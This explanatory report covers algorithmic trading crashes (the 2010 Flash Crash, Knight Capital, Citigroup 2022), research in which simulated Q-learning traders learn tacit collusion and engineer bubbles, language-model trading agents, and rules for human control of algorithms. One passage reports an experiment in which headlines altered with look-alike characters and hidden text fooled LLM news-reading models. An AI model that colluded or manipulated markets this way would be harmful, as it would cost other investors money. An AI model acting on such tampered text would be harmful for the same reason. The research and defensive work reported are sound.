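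These findings are little evidence of whether algorithms keep quoting in a panic. Brogaard and colleagues found that HFT firms traded towards lasting values on the most volatile days, but a day's average can hide a few minutes in which the buyers disappear, as many did in the Flash Crash of May 2010. The New York study covers eight fairly ordinary months. Its explanation for the narrower spreads is also somewhat worrying, because if algorithms can quote more cheaply by being able to cancel an outdated offer almost instantly, they can cancel all their other offers just as fast.

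## How automated trading has caused or deepened crashes

In the Flash Crash, on the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share prices fell by 5–6% in a few minutes and recovered almost as quickly, with no economic news to explain it. Many of the programs that normally quote prices stopped doing so, while another program kept selling.

### The Flash Crash of 6 May 2010

The official account is *May 6, 2010 Market Event Findings*, by the staff of the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates American futures markets. A blog post, *Flash Crash report released* (2010), reproduces its summary. The report's account begins with Waddell & Reed, a mutual fund company, which decided to sell 75,000 E-mini futures, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in the shares it owned. An E-mini is a contract worth $50 times the S&P 500, an index of large American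 companies.

The company used an execution algorithm set to sell at 9% of the volume traded over the previous minute, with no minimum price or finishing time. Barclays Capital supplied the algorithm, but Waddell & Reed chose the settings. Selling 75,000 contracts this way took about 20 minutes. On an earlier occasion, the company had combined manual trading with several algorithms that took price and time into account, and selling the first 75,000 contracts had taken more than five hours.

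| Eastern time | What happened |
|---|---|
| By 2:30 | Worry about European debt has pushed share prices down. Buyers are bidding for $2.65 billion of E-minis, compared with nearly $6 billion early that morning. |
| 2:32 | The sell program starts. |
| 2:41–2:44 | HFT firms, which have built up a holding of about 3,300 contracts, sell about 2,000. The E-mini falls about 3%. |
| 2:45:13–2:45:27 | HFT firms rapidly buy contracts from and resell them to each other. The E-mini falls another 1.7%. |
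| 2:45:28 | The exchange pauses E-mini trading for five seconds. |
| About 2:51 | The sell program finishes, with prices rising fast. |
| About 3:00 | Most shares are back to normal prices. |

### How rising volume sped up the selling

The 9% rule used volume to gauge how much the market could absorb, but volume is a bad guide when traders are passing the same contracts around. In the 14 seconds before the pause, HFT firms traded more than 27,000 contracts but ended up with only about 200 more than they started with. The program's rule counted all of those trades as volume.

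The program's own sales can also add to the volume that sets its next sales. Suppose other investors trade a steady 20,000 contracts a minute, and each contract the program sells changes hands *n* times, counting the first sale. If the program's selling settles at a steady rate, that rate must satisfy:

*sales per minute = 0.09 × (20,000 + n × sales per minute)*

| Times each contract changes hands | Program's sales per minute |
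|---|---|
| 1 | about 2,000 |
| 5 | about 3,300 |
| 10 | 18,000 |
| 12 or more | no steady rate: sales rise every minute until the order is complete |

These numbers are invented, and on the actual day volume also rose for reasons unrelated to the program. But the official report describes the same mechanism, in which the program sold faster as volume rose, even though the market had arguably not yet absorbed its earlier sales.

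However, the feedback cannot be the whole explanation. The program sold about 35,000 contracts between 2:32 and 2:45, or some 2,700 a minute, as prices fell. It sold the other 40,000 in about the next six minutes, more than twice as fast at nearly 6,700 a minute, yet prices rose throughout because buyers had returned.

### The five-second pause

An automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange triggered the pause. The safeguard is meant to prevent a cascade of stop orders, in which each sale pushes the price down far enough to trigger the next (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2017, *The Flash Crash*). The exchange stops trading if such a cascade would move the E-mini by more than six index points. During the pause, traders can enter, change or cancel orders, but nothing trades. The exchange then restarts the market with an auction like the one that opens each day.

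CME Group (2010), which owns the exchange, said the pause led to the recovery by giving traders time to provide liquidity. The timing fits, since prices stabilised as soon as trading resumed. But Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016), in a draft paper also called *The Flash Crash*, point to a change in trade reporting at almost the same moment. Published reports of trades in SPY, a fund that tracks the S&P 500, had been running later and later since the crash began. Once the delay reached 90 seconds, the late reports were marked as late, and prices began to recover immediately afterwards. Traders may have come back because they could again tell which prices were current. Aldrich and colleagues call this idea preliminary, and the delays may have been just a symptom of heavy trading.

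### One-cent shares

A separate crisis hit individual companies' shares while the E-mini was recovering. Many market makers' programs were built to pause after a large price move so that staff could check what was happening, and on 6 May many of them paused at about the same time. Staff had to work out whether the prices were real or a data error, and some feared a catastrophe they had not heard about yet. Some firms resumed with wider spreads or smaller offers, and a significant number withdrew completely. Others went back to trading by hand but could only keep up with a few shares.

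Each pause made sense for the firm that had programmed it, but together the pauses removed many of the market's buyers. Falling prices also triggered stop-loss orders from ordinary investors. An order to sell at any price could then reach a stub quote, a placeholder bid as low as one cent that market makers posted to meet an obligation to keep quoting. According to a source that Aldrich and colleagues quote, shares in the consulting firm Accenture fell from $39.98 at 2:46 to one cent at 2:49, and were back at $39.51 by 2:50.

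More than 98% of the shares traded between 2:40 and 3:00 changed hands within 10% of their 2:40 price. But over 20,000 trades, in more than 300 securities, took place at prices at least 60% away from the 2:40 price. The exchanges and the brokers' self-regulatory body cancelled all those trades that evening.

### The dispute over blame

Waddell & Reed denied that its trades had disrupted the market. In a statement reported in FOW's *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in 'flash crash' probe*, the company said the market normally absorbed trades of that size easily, and that the E-mini had rallied during its selling. But the price first fell by more than 5% in four and a half minutes while the program sold, and it rallied only after the pause.

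The trading totals are also evidence against the company. Between 2:32 and 2:45, investors cutting their holdings sold over 80,000 contracts, while investors adding to theirs bought about 50,000. The program sold 35,000, slightly more than the gap of about 30,000, so without it the two sides would have been roughly in balance. However, some of the buyers presumably bought only because the price had dropped.

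Kirilenko and colleagues investigated the role of HFT using records of every E-mini trade from 3 to 6 May, with codes for the accounts on both sides. They looked for accounts that traded constantly without building up a large position, and classified the 16 most active as high-frequency traders and the rest as market makers. They then compared how each group's holdings moved with prices, second by second, on the three days before the crash and during it.

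The high-frequency traders behaved much as they had before. They tended to buy as prices rose and sell as prices fell, and together they never held more than about 4,000 contracts. They sold about 2,000 of their contracts in the middle of the fall. The market makers did change their behaviour, but they kept the contracts they had bought until after the pause.

The HFT firms could have contributed to the crash even while behaving as usual. A limit of 4,000 contracts is harmless on an ordinary day, but it is soon used up when one seller has 75,000 to sell. In a 2014 version of their paper, Kirilenko and colleagues wrote that HFT firms did not cause the crash but contributed to it by demanding to trade immediately, ahead of everyone else. The summary of the published article omits that sentence. The article relies on data about completed trades, so it cannot show whether the same firms were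 cancelling their offers to buy, which is how liquidity usually disappears.

A third possible cause emerged in 2015, when the American authorities charged Navinder Sarao, a trader in London, with spoofing. Spoofing means placing orders with the intention of cancelling them, to give a false impression of supply or demand. The CFTC's *Federal Court in Chicago Orders U.K. Resident Navinder Singh Sarao to Pay* (2016) describes a program that kept four to six very large sell orders in the order book, each at least three or four price steps above the best offer. The program moved the orders whenever the market moved, so that they would hardly ever trade. On 6 May it ran for more than four hours and changed its orders over 81,000 times. The orders made up 20–29% of the sell side of the book.

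Sarao admitted the CFTC's charges, including that he had contributed to an extreme imbalance in the order book that day. Aldrich and colleagues tested whether the imbalance moved prices, using the exchange's record of the order book, which covers ten price levels on each side and is timed to the millisecond. They found little or no relationship between orders far from the best price and later price changes, and concluded that Sarao's spoofing was "highly unlikely" to have caused the crash. Sarao had also cancelled the orders at 2:40, about a minute before the steepest part of the fall. The researchers say they can't rule out an indirect effect, because some traders' programs may have reacted to those distant orders by pulling out.

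The sell program is the best-supported trigger. Aldrich and colleagues, who were not working for the regulators, also found that the program, combined with that day's nervous market, fits the data. But two programs at least as large had gone through in the previous twelve months, one of them Waddell & Reed's own, so size alone was not enough. The large order became a crash because it was sold fast into a thin market and other firms' limits and pauses followed. Bart Chilton, a CFTC commissioner, concluded in *Crash Cart* (2010) that "there was no one culprit".

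### Knight Capital, August 2012

On 1 August 2012, Knight Capital, a broker that accounted for about a tenth of all trading in American shares, mistakenly bought and sold billions of dollars of shares in 45 minutes. The cause is much clearer than that of the Flash Crash because the problem started inside one firm. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) reconstructs it in detail.

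The program at fault was a router, which split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent those to exchanges. For an order to buy 500 shares, it might send orders for 200, 200 and 100. It relied on a counter, which added up the shares bought so far, to stop once the customer had all 500.

Knight had stopped using the router's Power Peg function in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005 it moved the counter to another part of the software without testing whether Power Peg still worked. After that, Power Peg would keep sending orders if switched on, no matter how many shares it had already bought.

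In July 2012, Knight prepared for a new trading scheme at the New York Stock Exchange. Knight's programmers wrote new code to replace Power Peg and reused the setting that had once turned Power Peg on. A technician then copied the new code to seven of the router's eight servers but missed the last one. Nobody checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure requiring a check.

When the market opened on 1 August, the seven updated servers handled their orders correctly, but on the eighth server the reused setting started Power Peg. The router turned 212 customer orders into trades in more than 397 million shares, or almost 1.9 million per order.

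Knight's staff had several chances to prevent this or stop it sooner. Before the market opened, an internal system sent them 97 emails containing the words "Power Peg disabled", but Knight had not designed these messages as alerts and staff generally did not read them. Senior staff saw a huge position building in an account with a $2 million limit. The limit was not connected to any control that could stop orders, and the monitoring screen did not display it.

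One attempt to fix the problem made it worse when staff removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, so the old Power Peg code ran on those servers too. The router kept sending orders until Knight stopped it. By then the firm had bought about $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy and sold another $3.15 billion of shares it did not own. Closing these positions cost it over $460 million.

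Knight's trading also affected other investors, some of whom got worse prices than they otherwise would have, and others got better ones. In 37 stocks, the price moved by more than 10% while Knight accounted for over half of the trading. Knight later paid $12 million to settle the SEC's charges, the first the agency had brought under its rule on brokers' access to markets.

### Citigroup, May 2022

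On 2 May 2022, a Citigroup trader in London wanted to sell a basket of shares worth $58 million. The trader mistakenly entered 58 million as the number of units instead of the value, according to notices that Britain's Financial Conduct Authority and Prudential Regulation Authority published in 2024. This created an order to sell $444 billion of shares.

A pop-up window listed 711 warnings, but showed only the first 18 lines unless the trader scrolled down. The trader dismissed them all at once. Other controls, which the trader could not override, blocked $255 billion of the order. The remaining $189 billion went to an execution algorithm, which began selling it in portions scheduled over the rest of the day.

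The algorithm sold $1.4 billion of shares on European exchanges before the trader noticed and cancelled the order. Swedish shares were among the worst hit, and their main index briefly fell by around 8%. The damage could have been far worse, because the algorithm had sold less than 1% of the order it received. It was spreading the sales over the day, which gave the trader more time to step in than Waddell & Reed's settings had allowed in 2010. The two regulators fined Citigroup a total of £61.6 million.

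### False news on social media

On 23 April 2013, hackers took over the Associated Press news agency's Twitter account and posted that two explosions at the White House had injured President Obama. The Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large American companies, fell by about 1% within minutes. It recovered a few minutes later, after the agency and the White House had denied the story.

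Algorithms very probably had some part in the fall, but it is an assumption that they read the post. Many commentators blamed programs that scan news for words such as "explosion" and sell without waiting for a person. Such programs existed, and prices fell so fast that some of them plausibly sold, but a price chart does not show who sold first or why. A person who read the post could have sold within seconds. Market makers could also have withdrawn their bids, so that even modest selling moved prices a long way. Programs that never read news could then have sold just because prices were falling, as stop orders do.

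People helped spread a false report that moved US share prices on 7 April 2025. Shares had been falling for days over President Trump's new tariffs when posts on X claimed that his adviser Kevin Hassett had said Trump was considering a 90-day pause on them for every country except China. The television channel CNBC put the claim on screen, and the news agency Reuters reported it. The S&P 500 had been down more than 4% earlier that morning. It jumped to a gain of more than 3%, then lost that gain within minutes when the White House called the report false.

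A program that reads news agency headlines could have bought on this report, but so could anybody watching television. Two days later, Trump did announce a 90-day pause for most countries, and the index rose by 9.5%. The people or programs that bought on the false headline had therefore correctly judged what the news would be worth if true, so the size of the jump is not evidence of a malfunction. Their mistake was to trust the headline, as people at two large news organisations had also done.

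### Instructions that no longer fitted

In the three cases with an official investigation, the programs followed their instructions. Waddell & Reed's program kept selling at 9% of trading volume after volume had stopped being a sign of willing buyers. Knight's router ran code that no longer counted filled orders, and Citigroup's algorithm began spreading an impossibly large order over a day. None of the programs had a rule for recognising that something was wrong, so it was up to staff to stop them, apart from a few seconds in 2010 when an exchange paused trading.

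Knight and Citigroup could have found their faults by testing their own systems. Waddell & Reed's algorithm was harder to test because the danger came partly from how other firms' programs responded to its selling, and the company could not inspect those programs beforehand.

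## Trading programs that learn

The programs in those crashes followed rules that people had written. Other programs learn their own rules through reinforcement learning, trying actions and coming to favour those that earned more reward. In simulated markets, programs trained this way can earn more than they should be able to under competition. There is much less evidence about how many firms use such programs, or what the programs do in real markets.

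### How Q-learning works

Q-learning is one of the simplest kinds of reinforcement learning. The program keeps a table with a row for every situation it can meet and a column for every action it can take. Each cell holds a Q-value, an estimate of the total profit from taking that action in that situation and choosing the best-scoring action from then on. After each action, the program updates one cell:

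*new Q = (1 − α) × old Q + α × (profit + ρ × highest Q in the next situation)*

Here *α* is the forgetting rate, a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much weight the latest experience gets relative to everything before it. The discount factor *ρ* sets how much a profit next period is worth today.

Suppose *α* is 0.01, *ρ* is 0.95, and the table gives a Q-value of 100 to placing a large order after a quiet period. (At this discount, 100 is what a steady profit of 5 per period would be worth.) The program places the order, earns only 3, and reaches a situation where the highest Q-value is 90. The latest experience is worth 3 + 0.95 × 90 = 88.5, so the new Q-value is:

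*0.99 × 100 + 0.01 × 88.5 = 99.885*

One poor result barely changes the estimate. With an *α* of 0.5, the same result would cut it to 94.25, and one unlucky result could lead the program to stop choosing an action that is good on average.

The program picks some actions at random, often at first and then less and less, because it would never discover better actions if it always picked the one with the highest Q-value. The table doesn't describe how the market works or what other traders are trying to do. A person chooses the possible actions, the reward and the settings, and the program fills in the Q-values.

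### Two learning traders in a simulated market

*AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) tested whether Q-learning programs would learn to collude. Algorithmic collusion occurs when programs sustain profits above the competitive level without an agreement between their owners. In the simulated market, a new asset trades each period and expires at the end of it, like an option on its last day. Its true value varies randomly around an average of 1.

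| Participant | What it has to go on | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Two speculators (the learning programs) | The asset's true value, plus the previous period's value and price | Each picks one of 15 order sizes |
| Noise traders | Nothing relevant | Buy or sell a random amount |
| Investors who ignore news | The asset's average value | Buy more the further the price falls below that average |
| Market maker | Total orders from speculators and noise traders, and records of past periods | Sets the price, trying to avoid both a large inventory and a price far from the true value |

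Neither speculator can observe the other's orders or send it a message. Each speculator's table covers 3,100 situations (31 price levels × 10 past values × 10 current values), with 15 cells for each situation, or 46,500 in total.

In the main version, investors who ignore news play a large part in the market, and each extra unit the speculators buy raises the price by about 0.002. Suppose the asset is worth 2 this period, the noise traders do nothing, and the price would be 1 if the speculators stayed out. The paper's formulas then give these results:

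| Units bought | Price | First speculator's profit | Second speculator's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 167 each | 1.67 | 56 | 56 |
| 125 each | 1.50 | 63 | 63 |
| 188 by the first, 125 by the second | 1.63 | 70 | 47 |

If each speculator chooses the best order given what the other does, both end up buying 167 units. Both would earn more if they each bought 125, as a cartel would. But either could then earn 70 at the other's expense by buying 188, so the low orders should not last unless something discourages cheating.

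The researchers ran each experiment 1,000 times and let every run continue until neither program had changed its strategy for a million periods. They scored profits on a scale from 0 (competition) to 1 (a perfect cartel). Average scores were above 0 at every level of random trading they tried. The programs earned these above-competitive profits in two different ways, depending on the market.

### Punishing a rival's large orders

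When there was little random trading, the programs scored about 0.75, which meant profits roughly 10% above the competitive level. Both programs placed cautious orders as long as the last price was close to what cautious orders would produce. If it was further away, both switched to large orders, which cut their profits. Economists call this a price-trigger strategy. It discourages cheating because a program that places an extra-large order earns more at first but less once both switch to large orders.

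Three tests support this reading. In the first, the researchers added an unexpected order from the noise traders after the programs were fully trained. An order equal to 0.25% of a speculator's usual order did not change what the speculators did next. Orders of 2.5%, 11.5% and 15% all set off large orders in the following period, and the response was about equally strong for all three. A weaker response continued for one more period.

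In the second test, the researchers forced one program to place a larger order for a single period. That program gained and its rival lost, but in the next period both traded aggressively and earned less than usual. Finally, the researchers retrained the programs without access to the previous price. The punishments disappeared and the extra profit fell to zero.

How a program with no concept of a rival learns to punish one is less obvious. Dou and colleagues offer an explanation in three steps, which they describe as heuristic:

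1. Early in training, both programs mostly act at random. Large orders do better on average against a rival acting at random, so they get higher Q-values in every situation.
2. As random choices become rare, both programs place large orders all the time. Prices are therefore always far out, profits are low, and the Q-values for this situation fall.
3. Occasionally the price is closer to normal. A large order there leads straight back to the low-profit situation, so its Q-value falls too, while the Q-values of cautious orders hardly change because the programs rarely use them. Eventually the cautious orders have the higher score. Once both programs switch to them, profits rise and confirm the choice.

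The programs never learn that placing a large order after an extreme price is still a mistake for both of them, so they keep doing it, and this works as a punishment.

This kind of collusion works only if prices reveal what the other speculator did. Random trading hides that information. So does a shortage of investors who ignore news, because the market maker then focuses on inferring the asset's value from the orders it receives, so speculators have to keep their orders small enough to hide among the random ones. The researchers prove that even perfectly rational traders could not sustain a price-trigger strategy in either case. In the simulations, such collusion also weakened when the programs gave less weight to future profits, and when there were more than about four programs.

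Price-trigger strategies dominated only when noise was low, with the typical random order less than about 3% of the size of a speculator's order. Many real markets probably have far more noise than that, because people also trade to raise cash, rebalance a portfolio or follow a rumour.

### Giving up on large orders too soon

When there was a lot of random trading, the programs still earned more than the competitive level because they had wrongly learned that large orders were bad, not because they punished each other.

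To see how, take the same asset worth 2 and add noise traders who buy or sell 200 units:

| Noise traders | Each speculator's profit if both buy 167 | Each speculator's profit if both buy 125 |
|---|---|---|
| Buy 200 | −11 | 13 |
| Do nothing | 56 | 63 |
| Sell 200 | 122 | 113 |

Profits from the larger order vary more, so it produces more very bad results and more very good ones. The program corrects overestimates better than underestimates. It keeps using an order after a very good result, so further results bring the inflated Q-value back down, but it stops using an order after a very bad result, so the Q-value stays too low. Over time, the program drops large orders that would have been profitable, a fault that Dou and colleagues call over-pruning. When both speculators have this fault, they both trade cautiously and earn more.

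Forcing one program to place a larger order for one period again raised its profit and cost its rival money. This time the rival did not respond, and the first program went back to its cautious order even though the larger one had just earned it more.

The bias depends heavily on the forgetting rate, *α*. Profits were much lower when both programs used an *α* of 0.001 than when both used 0.01 or more, because a low *α* gives a single bad result less influence. How much the programs valued future profits made almost no difference. Over-pruning also occurred at every level of random trading when few investors ignored news, so it arises under much broader conditions than punishment does.

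Noise therefore has opposite effects on the two kinds of collusion. Extra profits were high with very little random trading, fell as it increased, and rose again when it was heavy. A regulator who tried to stop programs from monitoring each other by making prices harder to read might encourage over-pruning instead.

### What collusion does to prices

Both kinds of collusion make prices less informative. The paper measures this by comparing the variance of the speculators' orders with that of random orders, since only the speculators' orders contain information about the asset's value. In the main version, a perfect cartel's orders are three-quarters the size of competing traders' orders, so their variance is nine-sixteenths as large and the measure falls by about 44%. In the example without noise, the cartel's price of 1.50 is 0.50 below the true value, compared with 0.33 under competition.

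The speculators still move the price towards the asset's value, as high-frequency firms did on Nasdaq, but they stop sooner, at other traders' expense. With little noise, the two programs earned about 54 each per period on average, and the investors who ignore news lost about 108. Those investors would have lost most of that even if the speculators had competed, and collusion added roughly a tenth. With heavy noise, the programs earned about the same, but 20 of the total came from noise traders and 88 from the investors who ignore news.

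### How far the results apply

Dou and colleagues chose the most basic form of Q-learning to make their results easier to interpret, and they accept that real trading programs may not rely on it. One objection is that their programs are too simple to represent what a trading firm would build. However, they found that giving the programs a longer memory of prices and orders strengthened the price-trigger kind of collusion, so simplicity probably didn't create that kind.

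This objection is stronger against over-pruning, a fault that better engineering could remove. With heavy noise, a program with a low *α* did very well against a rival with a high one, so firms would have good reason to improve their software. The researchers reply that rivals would then improve theirs too, until nobody earned much, and that programs might avoid this outcome. When the researchers let programs choose their own *α*, the programs settled on high values that kept profits up for both. But in practice engineers choose much of a program's design, and the race for microseconds in London suggests that firms will pay for an advantage even when rivals soon match it.

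The length of training is a bigger problem. The simulations took between 20 million and 50 billion periods to settle. At one period per second of the American trading day, that is between three and about 8,500 years. In slides that respond to *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* and share its title, Yang asks whether anyone trains a trading program for that long before using it. He also doubts that real markets stay the same for long enough, or provide enough data.

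Simulated training is quick, with a full set of 1,000 runs taking at most six hours on a cluster with 400 processor cores. However, the two programs trained against each other, and competing firms would have no obvious way to arrange that before their programs met in a real market.

Newer algorithms may learn faster. Frick (2026), in *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, simulated two firms setting prices for competing products. He replaced Q-learning's table with neural networks, which can apply what they learn from one price to similar prices. Some of his programs learned to collude within about 50,000 periods, compared with about a million in earlier work with Q-learning. In 36% of simulations, the programs learned punishments that made a one-period price cut unprofitable. But the speed-up may not carry over to trading, because his market had no random demand or private information,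 which make collusion between speculators difficult.

Frick also cites a study of German petrol stations, which found that profit margins rose by almost a third where nearby competitors had adopted pricing algorithms, while a station that adopted one alone saw no significant change. The increase took a couple of years to appear. The finding makes it more plausible that pricing programs can weaken competition outside a simulation. Still, petrol stations have a few local rivals whose prices are on display, whereas a trader on an exchange usually can't tell who placed an order.

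Another complaint is about the word "collusion". Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, counts 322 uses of it and its variants in the Wharton paper's 44 pages, even though the paper's abstract says there was no "agreement, communication, or intent". He argues that colluding means having a secret agreement, so collusion without an agreement makes no sense.

The researchers define collusion by behaviour. Traders collude if they jointly earn more than they would under competition and each passes up a short-term gain it could make at the others' expense. Brown is right that this differs from the ordinary meaning and from what the law usually looks for. His objection is strongest for over-pruning, where two programs make the same mistake and neither reacts to the other. A price-trigger strategy is closer to the ordinary meaning, because the programs do punish cheating.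 The dispute is about what to call the result, and other investors in the simulation lose the same amount whichever name is used.

The choice of word matters for enforcement. Goldstein (2026), in slides for a European Central Bank forum, points out that investigators detect human collusion through communication or shared intent, and these programs have neither. An investigator could look for retaliation after a large order, but over-pruning would not produce any. Goldstein also acknowledges that he and his colleagues rely on simulations because suitable data from real markets are not readily available.

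### Creating bubbles for trend followers

In the original simulations, the programs earned extra profits by trading too little, but later work by the same team describes programs that earn them by trading too much. *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning* (Dou, 2026) adds investors who buy because the price has been rising and sell because it has been falling. The speculators also have planning modules, which estimate how an order now will affect opportunities several steps later.

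Suppose two speculators buy a share at $100 and push its price up to $104 (the numbers are invented). Trend followers notice the rise and push it to $110. The speculators then sell to them, and the price falls back. Traders who know that $110 is too high could bet against the bubble, but in the model they have limited means to do so.

This plan is harder to sustain than placing small orders. Once the price reaches $110, each speculator wants to sell before the other does. If one sells so early that no large bubble forms, the other can do little to punish it. In the simulations, programs with planning modules nevertheless learned to buy together and sell together without communicating, using a more complicated set of price triggers. When trend following was strong, they settled on strategies that created bubbles and then crash-like reversals. The same strategies also work downwards, with speculators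 selling to push the price too low and then buying back.

Human traders have long tried to profit from trend followers in the same way. The new finding is that separate programs learned to do it together without anyone telling them to. But this happened in a simulated market designed with many investors to exploit and few traders able to stop it. Real speculators would face people who might recognise the pattern, and Goldstein notes that early theoretical work suggests humans may still have an advantage over trading programs in many cases.

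Learning programs do not always make markets less stable. Yang simulated speculators deciding whether to attack a currency, where an attack succeeds only if enough of them join in. Q-learning programs attacked less often and so avoided triggering crises. The likely reason is the same bias against variable results that leads to over-pruning.

In simulations of a mutual fund, by contrast, Q-learning investors withdrew their money too readily when there was a risk of default. Withdrawing is the safe choice for one investor, but a fund that faces many withdrawals at once may have to sell its assets cheaply. The programs' caution can therefore prevent a crisis in one market and worsen one in another.

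### Language models and herding

A Q-learning program starts with an arbitrary or very rough table and learns only from its own trades. A language model has already been trained on a huge amount of text, including books and news about investing, so it can trade from the first day if someone describes the market to it. An AI agent built on such a model can plan and carry out a series of actions, such as reading a company's results, comparing them with the share price and placing an order.

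In *Can Large Language Models Trade?* (2025), Lopez-Lira built a simulated stock market with an order book and let language-model agents trade in it. Each agent had instructions to act as a particular kind of trader, such as a value investor, a trend follower or a market maker. The agents generally kept to their strategies, and their trading produced some features of real markets, including bubbles and slow reactions to news.

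That resemblance is weaker evidence than it looks, because the models were trained on text about bubbles and how trend followers behave, and may be repeating it. The agents' behavior also depends heavily on their instructions. In similar simulated markets, researchers made bubbles larger or smaller by changing the prompts to strengthen or weaken a particular tendency in the agents' reasoning. Results from one set of prompts may therefore be a poor guide to agents that a trading firm has instructed differently.

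The main worry about language models is herding, when many traders take the same side at the same time. If many firms use the same few models, their agents might interpret news the same way and all try to sell at once. This does not always happen in simulations. In the mutual fund simulations, language models understood the situation better than Q-learning programs did, but coordinated less well because they formed different beliefs about it. Those differences made their behaviour harder to predict, but they also make it less likely that everyone withdraws together.

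Evidence from real portfolios is suggestive. The Straits Times' *Wall Street’s AI race is fuelling new fears of crowded trading* reports on a study of nearly a million institutional fund holdings by Shuchen Meng and Xupeng Chen at New York University. They found that portfolios had become more alike as AI spread through the investment industry, particularly among firms that used it more.

This was observed in real investments, but it does not establish that AI caused the change. Firms that use more AI may differ in other ways that lead them to the same shares, such as their size or the kind of fund they run. Firms that hold similar shares also won't necessarily sell them at the same time, although the overlap makes the damage worse if they do.

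Meng and Chen's best-known figure comes from a model in which the extra return from a successful trading signal halves in roughly 18 months, compared with five to seven years before AI spread. At that rate, a signal that beats the market by 4% a year would beat it by 2% after 18 months and 1% after three years. This faster decline is bad for fund managers but may be partly good for prices, because a signal stops working when enough people have traded on it to correct the price.

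Trading programs that rely on the same language model could also make the same mistake. The Straits Times describes an experiment at the University of Liechtenstein with ten trading models that used language models to judge the tone of financial news. All ten made money over a 14-month period ending in April 2025. The researchers then altered some headlines in ways a human reader would barely notice, for example by replacing letters with nearly identical characters or inserting hidden text. The changes fooled every model, and in the worst case, tampering with news about one stock on one day reduced a model's total return by about 18 percentage points.

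False news has moved markets before, as when a false post appeared on the Associated Press's hacked account in 2013. People could read that post and doubt it, but these altered headlines looked normal to them. The experiment measured the damage to each model's own returns. How far prices would move if many firms made the same error is still speculation.

### What firms use now

Some reinforcement learning has reached real markets. Dou and colleagues mention that the SEC approved a Nasdaq order type that uses it. The learned part only adjusts how long an order waits before it can trade, and an investor still decides what to buy or sell. Dou and colleagues also report that leading digital trading platforms are endorsing trading bots based on reinforcement learning and that major hedge funds are adopting AI. However, a fund can adopt AI without letting a program choose its own trades, for example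 by using a language model to summarise company reports.

The most recent official assessment is a letter of 1 April 2026 to Parliament's Treasury Committee from Sarah Breeden, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability. In the letter, *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*, she writes that the evidence suggests financial firms have not yet adopted generative or agentic AI in a way that would present systemic risk. A year earlier, the Bank had judged that autonomous AI trading models did not appear to be widely deployed.

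The 2026 statement could be true even if some firms already use AI agents, as long as their use is too small or limited to threaten the financial system. The Bank gets its information from supervising banks and insurers, from surveys, and from meetings with other market participants. The meetings matter because the Bank does not supervise all trading firms.

Officials are more worried about future risks. Breeden writes that the risks are likely to increase, "potentially rapidly", because financial firms increasingly intend to use more advanced AI. In a 2025 survey by the Alternative Investment Management Association, a hedge fund trade body, 58% of fund managers expected to use AI more in their investment process, up from 20% two years earlier, the Straits Times reports. Both are predictions, and the survey question would cover a research assistant as well as a program that trades.

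According to Dou and colleagues, Gary Gensler made the stronger claim, while he chaired the SEC, that machines in high-frequency trading were already showing cooperative behaviour without human input. If true, this would be the closest thing to a real-world example of the researchers' result. The claim is hard to verify because programs that react to the same price within microseconds can appear to cooperate when each is following its own rule.

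The Treasury Committee had accused the Bank of a "wait and see" approach and recommended stress tests designed around AI. Breeden rejects the accusation but agrees that such tests are useful. The Bank's Financial Policy Committee, which watches for threats to the whole financial system, has asked for more work on AI agents in payments and financial markets. The Bank is also developing simulations with foreign counterparts to find out when trading agents would herd and make a market shock worse. That work may examine whether an agent's goal should reflect public policy aims as well as its owner's profit.

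## Human control over trading algorithms

Staff at a trading firm decide whether a program may run and how much it may trade, and software checks each order against their limits. Staff seldom approve orders individually, but they watch the program while it trades and can shut it down. European Union and United States law requires most of these controls.

The general EU duties are in Article 17 of MiFID II, the EU's main law on securities trading. *Authorisation and operating conditions for investment firms* reproduces the British copy. The detailed duties are in *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2016), usually called RTS 6. The main American rule is SEC Rule 15c3-5, the market access rule, which covers brokers that trade on an exchange or give customers access to one.

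For a firm in the EU, control passes through these hands:

| Stage | Who is in control | What they can do |
|---|---|---|
| Before launch | A person chosen by senior management | Approve or refuse the program |
| Before each order | Software, using limits that staff have set | Block the order |
| During trading | The program's trader and separate risk staff | Adjust or stop the program |
| In an emergency | The firm | Cancel all its waiting orders |
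| In a sudden price move | The exchange | Halt trading |
| Afterwards | The regulator | Obtain the firm's records |

### Approval and testing

RTS 6 requires a firm that has written a new market-making program to test it on systems separate from the ones it trades with. The tests must establish that the program does not behave in unintended ways, that it keeps working in a stressed market and that staff can switch it off. Another test checks that the program reads the exchange's data properly and works with the exchange's matching rules.

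A person designated by senior management must then authorise the launch. Before the launch, the firm must also limit how many securities the program trades, the price, value and number of its orders, the positions it can build up and the number of exchanges it uses.

Article 17 requires a firm to notify its regulator that it uses algorithmic trading, and the regulator may then ask for a description of the firm's strategies, limits and tests. The regulator does not have to approve the program, so the firm's own staff do most of the checking. Compliance staff need only a general understanding of how the algorithms work, but they must stay in contact with colleagues who know the details.

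Later changes to trading software also need a review. The firm has to record what each material change was, when it was made, who made it, and who approved it. Knight Capital had no written procedure for such a review.

Once a year, the firm must also test its systems at twice the highest message traffic and trading volume of the previous six months. This checks whether the computers can cope with a very busy day, but it is much less useful for predicting how other firms' programs will respond. Such responses were a large part of the danger in the Flash Crash.

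### Limits checked before each order

The European Commission requires several automatic checks on orders. A price collar blocks any order priced outside a set range. For example, with a collar of 5% around a last price of $20, the software would block an offer to buy at $21.50. Other limits cap the value of an order, the number of shares in it and the number of messages the firm sends. A throttle disables a strategy after it has run a set number of times and keeps it off until a designated staff member turns it back on.

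RTS 6 and the American rule both leave the size of these limits to the firm. The Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 240.15c3–5* (2011) requires a broker's controls to reject orders that would take a customer or the broker over a pre-set credit or capital threshold, orders with an inappropriate price or size, and orders that look like duplicates. The broker must keep "direct and exclusive control" of its financial limits, and its chief executive must certify every year that the controls comply.

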